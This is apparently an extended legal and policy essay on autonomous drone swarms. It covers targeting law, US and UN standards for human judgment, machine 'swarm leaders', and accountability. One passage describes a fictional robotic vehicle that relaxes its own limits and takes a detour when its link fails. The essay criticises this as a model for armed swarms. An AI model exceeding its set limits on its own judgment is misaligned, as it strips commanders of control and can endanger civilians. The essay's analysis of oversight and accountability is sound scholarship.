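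The targets of a drone swarm easily meet the requirement that they be "clearly separated." When states negotiated the Protocol, some wanted the phrase to mean far enough apart to attack individually. That wording didn't get into the text, but according to the ICRC, lawyers generally agree that whether targets count as clearly separated depends partly on the available weapons. The required distance was expected to shrink as targeting improved. The ICRC adds that an attacker can't turn separate targets into one by intending to use a weapon with a wide effect. If a drone can hit one truck and spare another 30 meters away, almost any two trucks in a town are separate targets.

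It is much less clear that the swarm treats the trucks as one target. It sends a different drone to each truck, which is what the ban is meant to make armies do. Only the commander's order, "destroy the air defenses in this town", groups the trucks together. Pollard's argument therefore depends heavily on judging legality when the commander authorizes the attack rather than when the drones strike.

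That choice is partly right. Proportionality concerns expected harm, so lawyers can't judge a commander by the outcome. But authorization may not be the last human decision. An operator who approves each strike while the swarm is in flight also decides on an attack, with newer information. The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch in any case. Pollard's argument is strongest against a swarm sent into a town under class or result approval with no dependable link, and has little force if an operator checks every target and its surroundings.

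One of Pollard's examples, an order to attack all males of military age in a city, is unlawful regardless of any theory of bombardment. Age and sex don't make someone a fighter, the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and it protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. A human platoon that carried out the same order would also break the law.

In the other example, the swarm attacks only tanks. Pollard accepts that software able to tell a tank from a pickup carrying a scaffold bar could, on its face, satisfy distinction. A harder problem arises in a town, where a commander who knows only that there are tanks somewhere inside it can't estimate who lives beside them. That alone could make many such attacks unlawful under the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions. So Pollard's conclusion about autonomous swarms in towns may be largely correct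 even if a swarm attack isn't a bombardment.

### Whether a person has to make the judgment

All of this assumes that people do the verifying and weighing, but lawyers disagree about whether they have to. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, finds that the law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires. Some states and experts think the law is about effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make the evaluations themselves.

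Some military lawyers who believe current law is sufficient take a version of the first view. They read Article 57 as requiring a particular analysis without specifying who or what performs it, and they expect that machines may one day do it at least as well as people. The article never uses the word "human", but "those who plan or decide upon an attack" most naturally means people, and the negotiators of the 1970s are very unlikely to have had a machine swarm leader in mind.

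Boulanin and colleagues also describe a middle position, in which only people carry the legal duties but may rely on machines, and perhaps should, when that makes unlawful harm less likely. This seems the most workable of the three. A drone with a thermal camera may well be better than a tired operator at telling a launcher from an inflatable copy. Judging the military value of a launcher beside the apartments is a different task, because that value fell from essential to minor when another launcher drove away. Someone would have to program that relationship into the swarm or make the judgment during the attack. In a desert with no civilians for 20 km, there would be almost no civilian harm to weigh against the launcher's value, so the objection to relying on the machine would be much weaker.

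The same study proposes three minimum conditions for using an autonomous weapon lawfully. People must be able to foresee its effects reliably, limit its operation as the law requires, and trace what it did back to the individuals involved. A commander who doesn't know which composition rule the drones will use has trouble foreseeing their effects. If the commander can't reach the swarm in flight, the limits set before launch have to hold for the whole flight.

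Governments and experts also disagree about whether one person must make the whole decision. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some assign it to a single commander, whom they consider best placed to judge the context. Others allow the chain of command to share it, which critics fear will let everyone avoid blame. In practice, staff may verify the eight launchers, the commander may decide that the corridor is worth the expected deaths, and the operator may watch for changes. This can work if each of them knows their part. It becomes dangerous if the staff expect the operator to check the apartments again and the operator assumes that the staff already have.

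Burak Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute calls the difficulty with swarms practical rather than doctrinal. That is mostly true for the eight launchers, because the existing rules give fairly clear answers once you know what each person knew and when. But whether a machine's check can count as doing "everything feasible" to verify a target is a doctrinal question. The ICRC, which also wants new treaty rules on autonomous weapons, measures an attacker's foresight against a "reasonable commander", a trained and experienced person who uses information from all reasonably available sources in good faith. For a strike beside the apartments, those sources might include a phone call from the local hospital to headquarters, which the drones would receive only if a person passed it on. *Combat Drones*, a law article on swarms, raises the question of whether a swarm's chain of command can fit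 the reasonable commander standard.

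## What national policies and the UN talks require of human judgment

The law of war doesn't specify how much of the verifying and weighing people must do themselves, so governments and campaigners have tried to define it with short formulas. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", campaigners call for "meaningful human control", and the text that UN delegates agreed on in September 2026 uses "control and human judgment". All three allow attacks in which a person approves each strike or a list of targets. They are much less clear about class approval, in which a person names a type of target and the machines find examples of it. A swarm leader can send other drones against targets it chooses only if class or result approval is allowed.

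### The American standard

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this design rule covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come before takeoff. A commander who picks the type of target, draws the 4 km by 3 km box and sets the 30-minute limit has exercised some judgment, even if nobody looks at a vehicle afterward.

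The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The United States told the UN in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment, which Just Security describes as deliberate vagueness. The vagueness makes sense because the crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to decide, while a staff planning a strike on a bunker may have days. But a swarm's designer can't tell from a standard that fits both cases whether an operator has to look at each vehicle.

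The directive's rules on displays and testing are more concrete. Trained operators must readily understand which actions they perform and which the system performs. For a swarm, the screen should therefore show whether the leader is proposing targets or attacking them. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The rules never mention swarms by name, but they come closest in requiring testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

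### The senior review and its exceptions

In practice, a few Pentagon officials decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research and engineering. The officials check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that tests have shown that people can exercise judgment when using it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

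Under Pentagon policy, a swarm that is allowed to attack any launcher in a given area counts as an autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon would have to review it but could then approve it. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon hasn't said so directly.

Weapons that are only semi-autonomous are exempt from the review. Their software may still track and identify targets, rank the targets a person has selected, and time the shots. These functions cover the auction among three drones and most of what a task-assigning leader does.

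Another exception covers weapons that defend deployed drones by attacking equipment, with an operator able to intervene. It would cover an escort that shoots down interceptors. The matching exception for bases and crewed vehicles is limited to local defense against urgent or massed attacks, but this one has no such limit. Someone could argue that a swarm hunting missile launchers is "defending" the drones those launchers might shoot at. That would stretch the word a long way, and the next version of the directive could easily rule it out.

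### Whether the directive covers a swarm leader

In the example of the 24 drones, the four leaders carry no warheads, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The followers carry warheads but attack only the targets a leader sends them. No single aircraft both selects a target and strikes it, so a lawyer who assessed each one separately would conclude that none is an autonomous weapon.

This reading is weak. The directive regulates weapon systems, and it makes more sense to treat the leader and its followers as one system than as 24. The directive also defines an operator as a person, so a target that came from a leader was not "selected by an operator". The followers therefore can't qualify as semi-autonomous.

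Still, the Pentagon could say outright that its definition covers machine leaders. CSIS proposes that the definition cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that commands the munitions. That would include a leader whether or not it carries a warhead. But the proposal would also cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which goes too far because software that schedules fuel deliveries could meet that test.

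Software that changes during use is a harder problem. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition calls for swarms that can adjust their target categories during a mission, when three senior officials can't meet to consider the change. They could approve a range of adjustments beforehand, but testers would then have to try the swarm at the limits of that range as well as at its original settings.

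### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update on June 5. It was due in early September but apparently had not come out by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders may never see all of the new policy.

The memorandum orders faster adoption of AI, but some of its definitions would favor human authority if the Pentagon adopted them. It calls for controllable systems, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A swarm that keeps selecting targets after losing its link would not meet that definition until contact returned. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes drones.

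The memorandum also limits how far a supplier can protect human judgment. It calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic, a US AI company, for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A swarm maker might therefore struggle to insist that an operator approve every strike.

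Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a June 12 letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first, but that Congress could usefully write the human role into law (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

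A Pentagon official told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text does not require this, and its review process exists to approve weapons that can work without an operator. The official may have been describing current practice, which a commander or a later defense secretary could change without violating the directive.

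### The Senate's defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules on June 10 as part of its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang, the bill would write the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons, intervene or stop them, and get enough data to monitor them. The weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

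NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. This is consistent with Liang's list, which covers what the machine must make possible, not how much a person must decide. A swarm could have a stop button, a good display and full records while its machine leader chose every target.

The records would be the most valuable part for a swarm, because they would show whether a person or the leader chose the vehicle, which a follower's own log may not show. The required fail-safe for manual control is less suited to a swarm, because one operator can take over one drone by hand but not 24. For a swarm, the fail-safe would need to be a reliable way to stop the whole group.

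The bill had not reached the Senate floor as of June 2026, and Liang called its path through Congress uncertain. Under the House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 5, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but would have more discretion.

### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Britain's 2022 defense policy on AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the system live or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The second option could allow class approval, since a box, a time limit and a type of target are all operating limits.

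NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify whether a person must choose a swarm's targets.

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described a narrow category of unacceptable autonomous weapons. Their features include a lack of human control throughout the mission and no way to stop them once started. Few swarms would fall into this category, because a commander who set the swarm's area of operation before launch and could still recall it could argue that neither feature applied.

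Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is an important way to comply with the law of war. But it wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That would let a state count its decision to launch a swarm as control, which matters for weapons like Russia's V2U, which apparently has no parts for operator control.

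### Ten years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The basic problem, that human control over a swarm would be unclear, was raised at the UN talks as early as 2016. The 11 guiding principles that members endorsed in 2019 didn't resolve it. Under one principle, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines. Another allows people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could cite that second principle to argue that engineers supplied the human judgment when they wrote the swarm's composition rule.

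From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked on a draft called the rolling text. In November 2024, it included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used nearly the same phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair had by then moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move made it easier to argue that the phrase added something to existing law, which also made it easier for opponents to reject.

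In the last week of talks, the wording changed to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer describes the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, a state could argue that a swarm's machine leader supplies the control and a person only the judgment.

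In the September 3 session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair softened another passage. An earlier version would have ensured an understanding of the weapon, but the revised one ensures only that the weapon "can be understood". A manual that explained the composition rule might satisfy this even if the commander had not read it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4. By then, swarms had largely dropped out of the discussion. In den Bosch didn't mention swarms when presenting the report to the preparatory meeting the following week.

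### How the UN text tells a list from a class

The agreed text is still useful for discussing swarms because the chair explained how to read its description of an autonomous weapon. The explanation appears in a UN speech-recognition transcript of the September 4 session.

The UN text describes autonomous weapons by what they are capable of, and the group rejected proposals to describe them by what they are designed for. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what the weapon is intended to do. Suppose a swarm can pick its own targets, but its army always makes it wait for an operator. The Pentagon might call that swarm semi-autonomous. Under the UN text it would probably count as autonomous, so the rules on testing and human judgment would apply to it. The UN approach is better for a machine that can change category when someone changes a setting.

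The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that is given only a category and determines which objects belong to it still counts as autonomous. This distinction is almost exactly the one between list approval and class approval.

It also helps with the tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. People chose the original group, but once the tanks have split up and nobody has kept them in view, the swarm has to work out which tanks were in that group. By the chair's reading, the approval has then become approval for a class of targets. The US directive leaves open whether it has.

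The chair's statement is a recorded understanding, not part of the text, so a government could dispute it. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu drone, put its own understandings on the record at the same session. It said the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase. It also said the text allows autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission limits that a person has already authorized. If selecting targets also counts as such a function, an order that sets a geographic box and a time limit would be enough under Türkiye's reading.

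### What the ICRC and campaigners want

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

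The other would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it can be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone reaches it. A missile launcher doesn't change like that, though it may already be wrecked or stand beside an apartment building. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July draft left it out.

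This limit might constrain a swarm more than any general phrase about control. The commander could still approve air-defense launchers as a class. But a swarm told to clear the air defenses couldn't choose to attack a generator that powers both a radar and a village's water pump, because a generator can be a military target only through its use. The limit would also be easier to test than an operator's state of mind, since inspectors could check which objects the target profiles describe.

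Campaigners care more about what the user knows. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems to users not choosing, or even knowing, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The group opposes any weapon that lacks meaningful human control, and it welcomed a passage in the 2024 draft that treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input" after activation. That wording would cover a weapon whose operator presses approve 24 times in a minute without looking.

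Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes users' understanding of how a weapon works a key part of meaningful control. The campaign argues that people can't meaningfully be held responsible without such control.

### The decision of November 21, 2026

By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In *A/RES/80/57*, the UN General Assembly had already asked members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". At the September meeting, Austria said the agreed version fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the text to become the basis for a treaty. Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, and China asked for one acceptable to all.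 Neither called for a binding treaty in its statement. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

On November 21, the convention's members agreed to hold further talks to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the effort as stalled, whereas The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) says the decision opens the way to an agreement. The decision creates no new duty for a commander with a swarm today.

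### The three formulas and the four levels of approval

The table applies each formula to the four levels of approval. The American column assumes the 2023 directive applies, and the UN column uses the chair's explanation. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so that column relies on Article 36 and on the conditions Kayser and Pletsch wrote for PAX. Those conditions require users to understand the weapon's surroundings and what triggers it, and to be able to limit its use.

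| Object of approval | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" | "Control and human judgment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | Clearly permits | Clearly permits, if the operator has time and a usable picture | Clearly permits |
| A list | Clearly permits | Clearly permits, if the information is current | Clearly permits |
| A class | Leaves open; normally needs senior review | Leaves open for objects within tight limits; PAX would forbid it for people | Leaves open; the effects must be foreseeable and limited |
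| A result | Leaves open; normally needs senior review | Clearly forbids, if the machines choose the kinds of target | Leaves open, but hard to justify near civilians |

In all three columns, "permits" means only that the formula does not prohibit the attack. An attack on an approved list can still be unlawful if the strikes would kill too many civilians.

The clearest disagreement is over result approval. The campaigners' conditions rule it out because a person who orders a swarm to clear the air defenses and leaves the rest to the machines can't know what will trigger an attack. The American directive would let reviewers approve the swarm if they were satisfied that its attacks would stay within the commander's intentions, though that is difficult to show when the order names no kind of target.

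The UN text bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It might allow an order to clear an area of open sea that holds only enemy warships, but it would almost certainly ban the same order in a town.

Whether class approval meets these standards depends on the details of the order. In the box with 10 launchers and 100 harmless vehicles, the commander can anticipate the effects fairly well. A machine leader working alone would have the swarm attack about five of the harmless vehicles. The mission would probably fail the UN test, because anticipating this harm doesn't limit it. It should also fail the campaigners' test, because 12 square kilometers and half an hour are loose limits for a place with so much traffic. The American reviewers ought to reject it as well, though the "appropriate" standard doesn't require them to use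 any particular threshold.

Now suppose the same swarm, with the same leader and software, has a box of one square kilometer of empty desert and a limit of three minutes, and a drone has just confirmed that the only vehicles there are two launchers. A commander could then defend class approval under all three formulas.

The adjective used to describe human judgment or control matters less than who interprets it and what an order must contain. "Appropriate" leaves the decision to Pentagon officials, and Russia and Türkiye would leave the meaning of control largely to each government. Delegates could use the next two years to agree on a short list of limits that every swarm order must state: the area, the duration, the types of target, the maximum number of strikes, and how long a drone may lose sight of a target before a person has to look again. Governments would probably refuse to fix the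 numbers in a treaty, because a desert and a town need different ones. They would more easily accept a rule that commanders must write the numbers down, and investigators could check compliance after an attack.

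## Whether a swarm leader can stand in for a junior officer, and who answers for its errors

Even an order that states the area, duration, types of target and maximum number of strikes leaves some choices to whoever carries it out. In a human unit, a junior officer often makes those choices, and some military writers would give a machine a similar role. The comparison works fairly well for choosing routes and dividing the work, but badly for choosing targets near civilians. It fails for responsibility, because a swarm leader can't stand trial as a junior officer can.

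### Mission command and decentralized execution

Under mission command, a commander states an operation's purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the means. A commander might tell a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so a convoy can cross, without specifying where to put the machine guns. If the enemy comes by boat instead of by road, the commander expects the lieutenant to move the guns without asking.

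Hepworth and colleagues trace mission command to the Prussian army some 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command. Its main attraction is that subordinates can adapt when plans go out of date faster than headquarters can rewrite them. In a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Australian doctrine goes further and makes it a duty for subordinates to use their initiative within the commander's intent.

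US Air Force doctrine combines centralized command with decentralized execution. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Thomas Enloe, an Air Force engineer, applies this to swarms. A swarm that needs constant central instructions stops working when the link fails, so Enloe wants each drone to navigate by itself and follow a few simple rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying near its neighbors. Each drone could then take a mission-type order and carry it out with the others.

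Enloe's comparisons with human pilots are all about flying. A pilot without GPS can follow a coastline, and knows without being told not to hit the aircraft in front. Enloe also accepts that execution may become less precise, which is acceptable for keeping formation over open water but not for picking targets in a town. The essay makes a reasonable case for drones that can fly without help, but gives no reason to let one of them choose targets for the rest. Its warning about central points also applies to a swarm leader.

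### The case for a machine lieutenant

The argument for using a swarm leader like a junior officer starts with the fact that armies already let lieutenants choose targets within a commander's intent, often while out of contact. This is lawful, and it works because the lieutenant is closer to events than headquarters is. A swarm leader is also close to events and can store the same purpose and limits. On this argument, a commander who may give the order to a lieutenant may also give it to a swarm leader, which can then pass parts of the task to its followers. Hepworth and colleagues write that a machine could break its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. They also expect robots to have something equivalent to a rank, as a sign of what they are suited for.

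The weak step in the argument for machine leaders is the claim that a machine can do a lieutenant's job, since nobody seriously disputes what armies let lieutenants do. In 2020, R. J. Bunker assessed for the Association of the United States Army which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Bunker thought a machine could accept risk but couldn't take part in mutual trust, and gave a mixed answer on four other principles: sharing an understanding of the mission, following the commander's intent, carrying out mission orders and using initiative. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust and risk but change all four mixed answers to yes, though they add that the shared understanding amounts only to "functional confidence" and that the machine's initiative has to stay within set limits.

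Those changes rest largely on a story that Hepworth and colleagues wrote themselves. In it, a robotic ground vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterward, and the soldier reaches surgery.

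The story is fictional, so it illustrates the idea without showing that a machine could carry it out. It is also a worrying model for an armed swarm, because the vehicle relaxed its own limits to serve the larger purpose when the link failed. A swarm leader that did this might follow a launcher out of its assigned area and into a village. A commander can usefully approve a detour after it has begun, but approval after a strike comes too late to prevent deaths.

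### What the machine would have to do

Suppose the order is to destroy the launchers in a given area so that aircraft can cross at noon. Programmers can store the target type, the area, the deadline and some of the purpose, for instance as a rule that ends the attack once the aircraft have crossed. That may be enough for a narrow purpose. But a lieutenant who finds a launcher with its crew gone and its tires burned may realize that it no longer threatens the aircraft, even though the order included nothing about crews or tires. A swarm leader would consider these signs only if its designers had prepared it to.

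Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines but have not even defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission. They also warn that people misread machines. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its software, and the soldiers could take this for affection. Similarly, a swarm leader that does not attack a truck beside a school might seem careful when its software had failed to recognize the truck.

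A machine has a harder time detecting that its purpose no longer applies, because the sign may be something nobody listed. A lieutenant who sees enemy soldiers walking about in the open and hears no gunfire may suspect a ceasefire and wait for headquarters to answer. Designers can make a swarm leader stop when its surroundings differ too much from those described in its orders. That would be a good default near civilians, but it would cause many needless halts, and designers would still have to choose which differences count.

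Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. Designers can build some refusals into a machine, such as a ban on striking anything marked with a red cross, and the machine would apply the ban without fear of punishment. It also wouldn't kill prisoners out of anger, as people have done. But these refusals are settings, and someone who can load a new target profile may be able to change them too. With a swarm, a commander who wants to kill every man of military age in a city might need only a technician, instead of the many soldiers normally needed, any of whom may refuse, warn others or testify later.

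States have agreed that machines can't be held accountable for violations of the law of war, as Boulanin and Bo (2023) note in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only human beings.

A swarm leader can therefore take over the parts of a lieutenant's job that someone could have written down beforehand, such as sending another drone when one fails. This covers a good deal of useful work, but not the judgments for which an army most needs a lieutenant on the spot.

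### The swarm as one guided weapon

The alternative is to treat the whole swarm as a guided weapon, with the leader as part of its guidance. Enloe's engineering definitions support this for some designs. Enloe counts drones that depend on continuous input from a central point as components of one system, and followers that strike whatever targets a leader sends them fit that description well.

Mission command has worked when a lieutenant achieves the commander's purpose by a method the commander never thought of, whereas a missile that does something its user never thought of has malfunctioned. Boulanin and colleagues' requirement that people be able to foresee an autonomous weapon's effects fits a missile better than a lieutenant.

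For legal purposes, it is better to view a swarm as a weapon, because that leaves every duty with a person. But this view can mislead, since most guided missiles go where someone aimed them, while a swarm approved to attack a class of targets may attack a vehicle that no person has seen. A sensible commander would plan partly as if the swarm were a subordinate, stating the purpose and the conditions for stopping, and accept responsibility for it as a weapon.

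### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as supervision by an operator who can see what a system is doing and intervene. They object that such supervision needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. They point out that armies assign responsibility through command, and that a general remains responsible for a battalion without watching every soldier. Under "meaningful human command", the commander would set the purpose and limits, and the machine would act within limits that the armed forces had tested and certified.

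This is a fair description of how large organizations work, and it accepts that no one can watch 24 drones at once. However, Hepworth and colleagues want to hold the military unit as a whole accountable. That might help a unit learn from its mistakes, but a criminal court has to connect an act and a state of mind to a particular person.

The back brief, in which a subordinate repeats the mission to the commander to show that they have understood it, would transfer well from mission command. The vehicle in the story gives one. A swarm leader could show its understanding more fully by marking every vehicle in the latest reconnaissance pictures that it would attack under the new order. If it marked a school bus, the commander would see a mistake that a correct repetition of the order would not have revealed.

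### Advance control directives

Devitt's more concrete version of meaningful human command is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would use an "advance control directive" to authorize what an autonomous system may do when nobody can intervene.

Before signing, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up long, uneventful missions. The directive would then state the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must record.

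Under Devitt's proposal, a commander who signs is responsible only if they also decide freely, know the relevant facts and are capable of the task, which includes reasoning about probabilities. A commander given partial information to serve someone else's agenda would not meet these conditions. This is one of the proposal's better features, because it discourages staff and suppliers from hiding a weapon's flaws and leaving the commander to take the blame.

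The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. Ample evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that machines are easier to limit than people and can't change their minds about the agreement. That is true, but in war the surroundings change and the enemy tries to change them. A commander would also be accepting risks on behalf of people in the strike area, whereas patients accept risks to their own bodies.

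A directive that covers many situations may also be too long for senior officers to study. Devitt suggests that the commander who signs it should know the system intimately and that more senior leaders need a suitable summary. The most senior leader could then know the least about what the swarm will do. Devitt presents the directive as a method and doesn't endorse any particular weapon. The directive seems most useful for narrow missions, such as Devitt's example of a torpedo sent to disable a ship. For a swarm in a town, it might be useful mainly as evidence of what the commander knew.

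### What the state answers for

Responsibility for a swarm's errors can fall on the state, on individuals or on both. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for SIPRI, examines how existing law would assign it.

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it, including the conduct of its armed forces, breaches a rule that binds it. Responsibility can arise from any breach of the law of war, including omissions and failures during development, and it doesn't require a criminal conviction. State responsibility suits swarms because the cause of a wrongful strike may be spread across a testing office, a headquarters and a ground station.

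Governments disagree about responsibility for accidents. The United States has said that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law. Switzerland has said that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions. Much depends on how much care the law requires before a swarm is used. The Swiss view gives an army a stronger reason to test its swarm thoroughly, but the American view is closer to how lawyers usually treat an honest mistake in targeting.

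A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in certain cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. But the state can also be responsible for its own failures, for example if it buys a swarm without the legal review it promised. Bo and colleagues note that other states rarely pursue such failures unless they are connected to a more serious breach, so an inadequate review may have no consequences until someone dies.

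### Why command responsibility needs human subordinates

A commander who deliberately sends a swarm against civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. A commander who is practically certain that the swarm will hit civilians can also be guilty of one. The case is harder when a commander knows there is a risk and takes it without good reason, which lawyers call recklessness.

Whether recklessness is enough for this kind of war crime depends on which law applies. The First Additional Protocol requires the act to be "wilful", which the ICRC and international tribunals have interpreted to include recklessness. The ICC's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which many scholars think excludes recklessness. Carelessness isn't enough under either text, though some national laws punish it. Failing to take precautions isn't a separate war crime, but it can help to prove intent.

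The doctrine of command responsibility makes a superior criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Some lawyers want to apply it to autonomous weapons because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent.

The doctrine of command responsibility presupposes human subordinates. There has to be a crime for the commander to prevent or punish, and a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Legally, a swarm leader has none, and a commander can't discipline it or hand it over for trial. According to Bo and colleagues, some scholars think a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon is similar enough to that with a human subordinate for the doctrine to apply. But this view conflicts with the UN principle that accountability can't pass to machines.

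Replacing a lieutenant with a machine can make a commander harder to convict. If a lieutenant deliberately destroys a family's truck after several complaints about similar acts, a court can convict the commander for ignoring the complaints. If a swarm leader destroys the truck after several reports of similar errors, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the prosecutor has to prove the commander's own intent, or recklessness where the law accepts it. Command responsibility can still apply if a human operator uses the swarm to commit a crime.

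### The operator and the designer

An operator who recognizes a civilian truck and approves the strike anyway is as responsible as a soldier who shoots at it. An operator who approves the strike because they wrongly trusted the software has probably been careless at most. Bo and colleagues add that confusing displays and the tendency to trust machines can make even carelessness hard to prove.

The operator's liability is less clear when they can only veto a strike. An operator who recognizes the truck and lets the countdown run out hasn't done anything in the ordinary sense. The First Additional Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from failing to act when under a duty to do so, but the negotiators of the ICC's statute couldn't agree on a general rule for omissions. Switching a swarm from approval to veto may therefore weaken a future prosecution as well as the operator's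 control. An army could reduce the problem by giving the operator an explicit written duty to stop any strike they recognize as unlawful.

Designers make important decisions about targets long before a war, but prosecuting them for war crimes would be difficult. The most plausible charge is aiding a crime. At the ICC, the prosecutor would have to show that the designer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and selling a product with a known weakness doesn't normally meet that standard. Prosecution may also be harder because the work predates the conflict or because several teams contributed to the faulty function. National laws on companies and negligence may be better suited to holding designers responsible.

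### The four difficulties in the SIPRI study

Bo and colleagues identify four reasons why it is difficult to trace a violation back to people. States disagree about what the law of war requires of people who use autonomous weapons, so they also disagree about what counts as a breach. The weapons' unpredictability worsens old disputes, especially over recklessness and accidents. Many people contribute to the result, and it is unclear how their duties fit together. Opaque software can make an incident hard to investigate, although digital logs might make some investigations easier.

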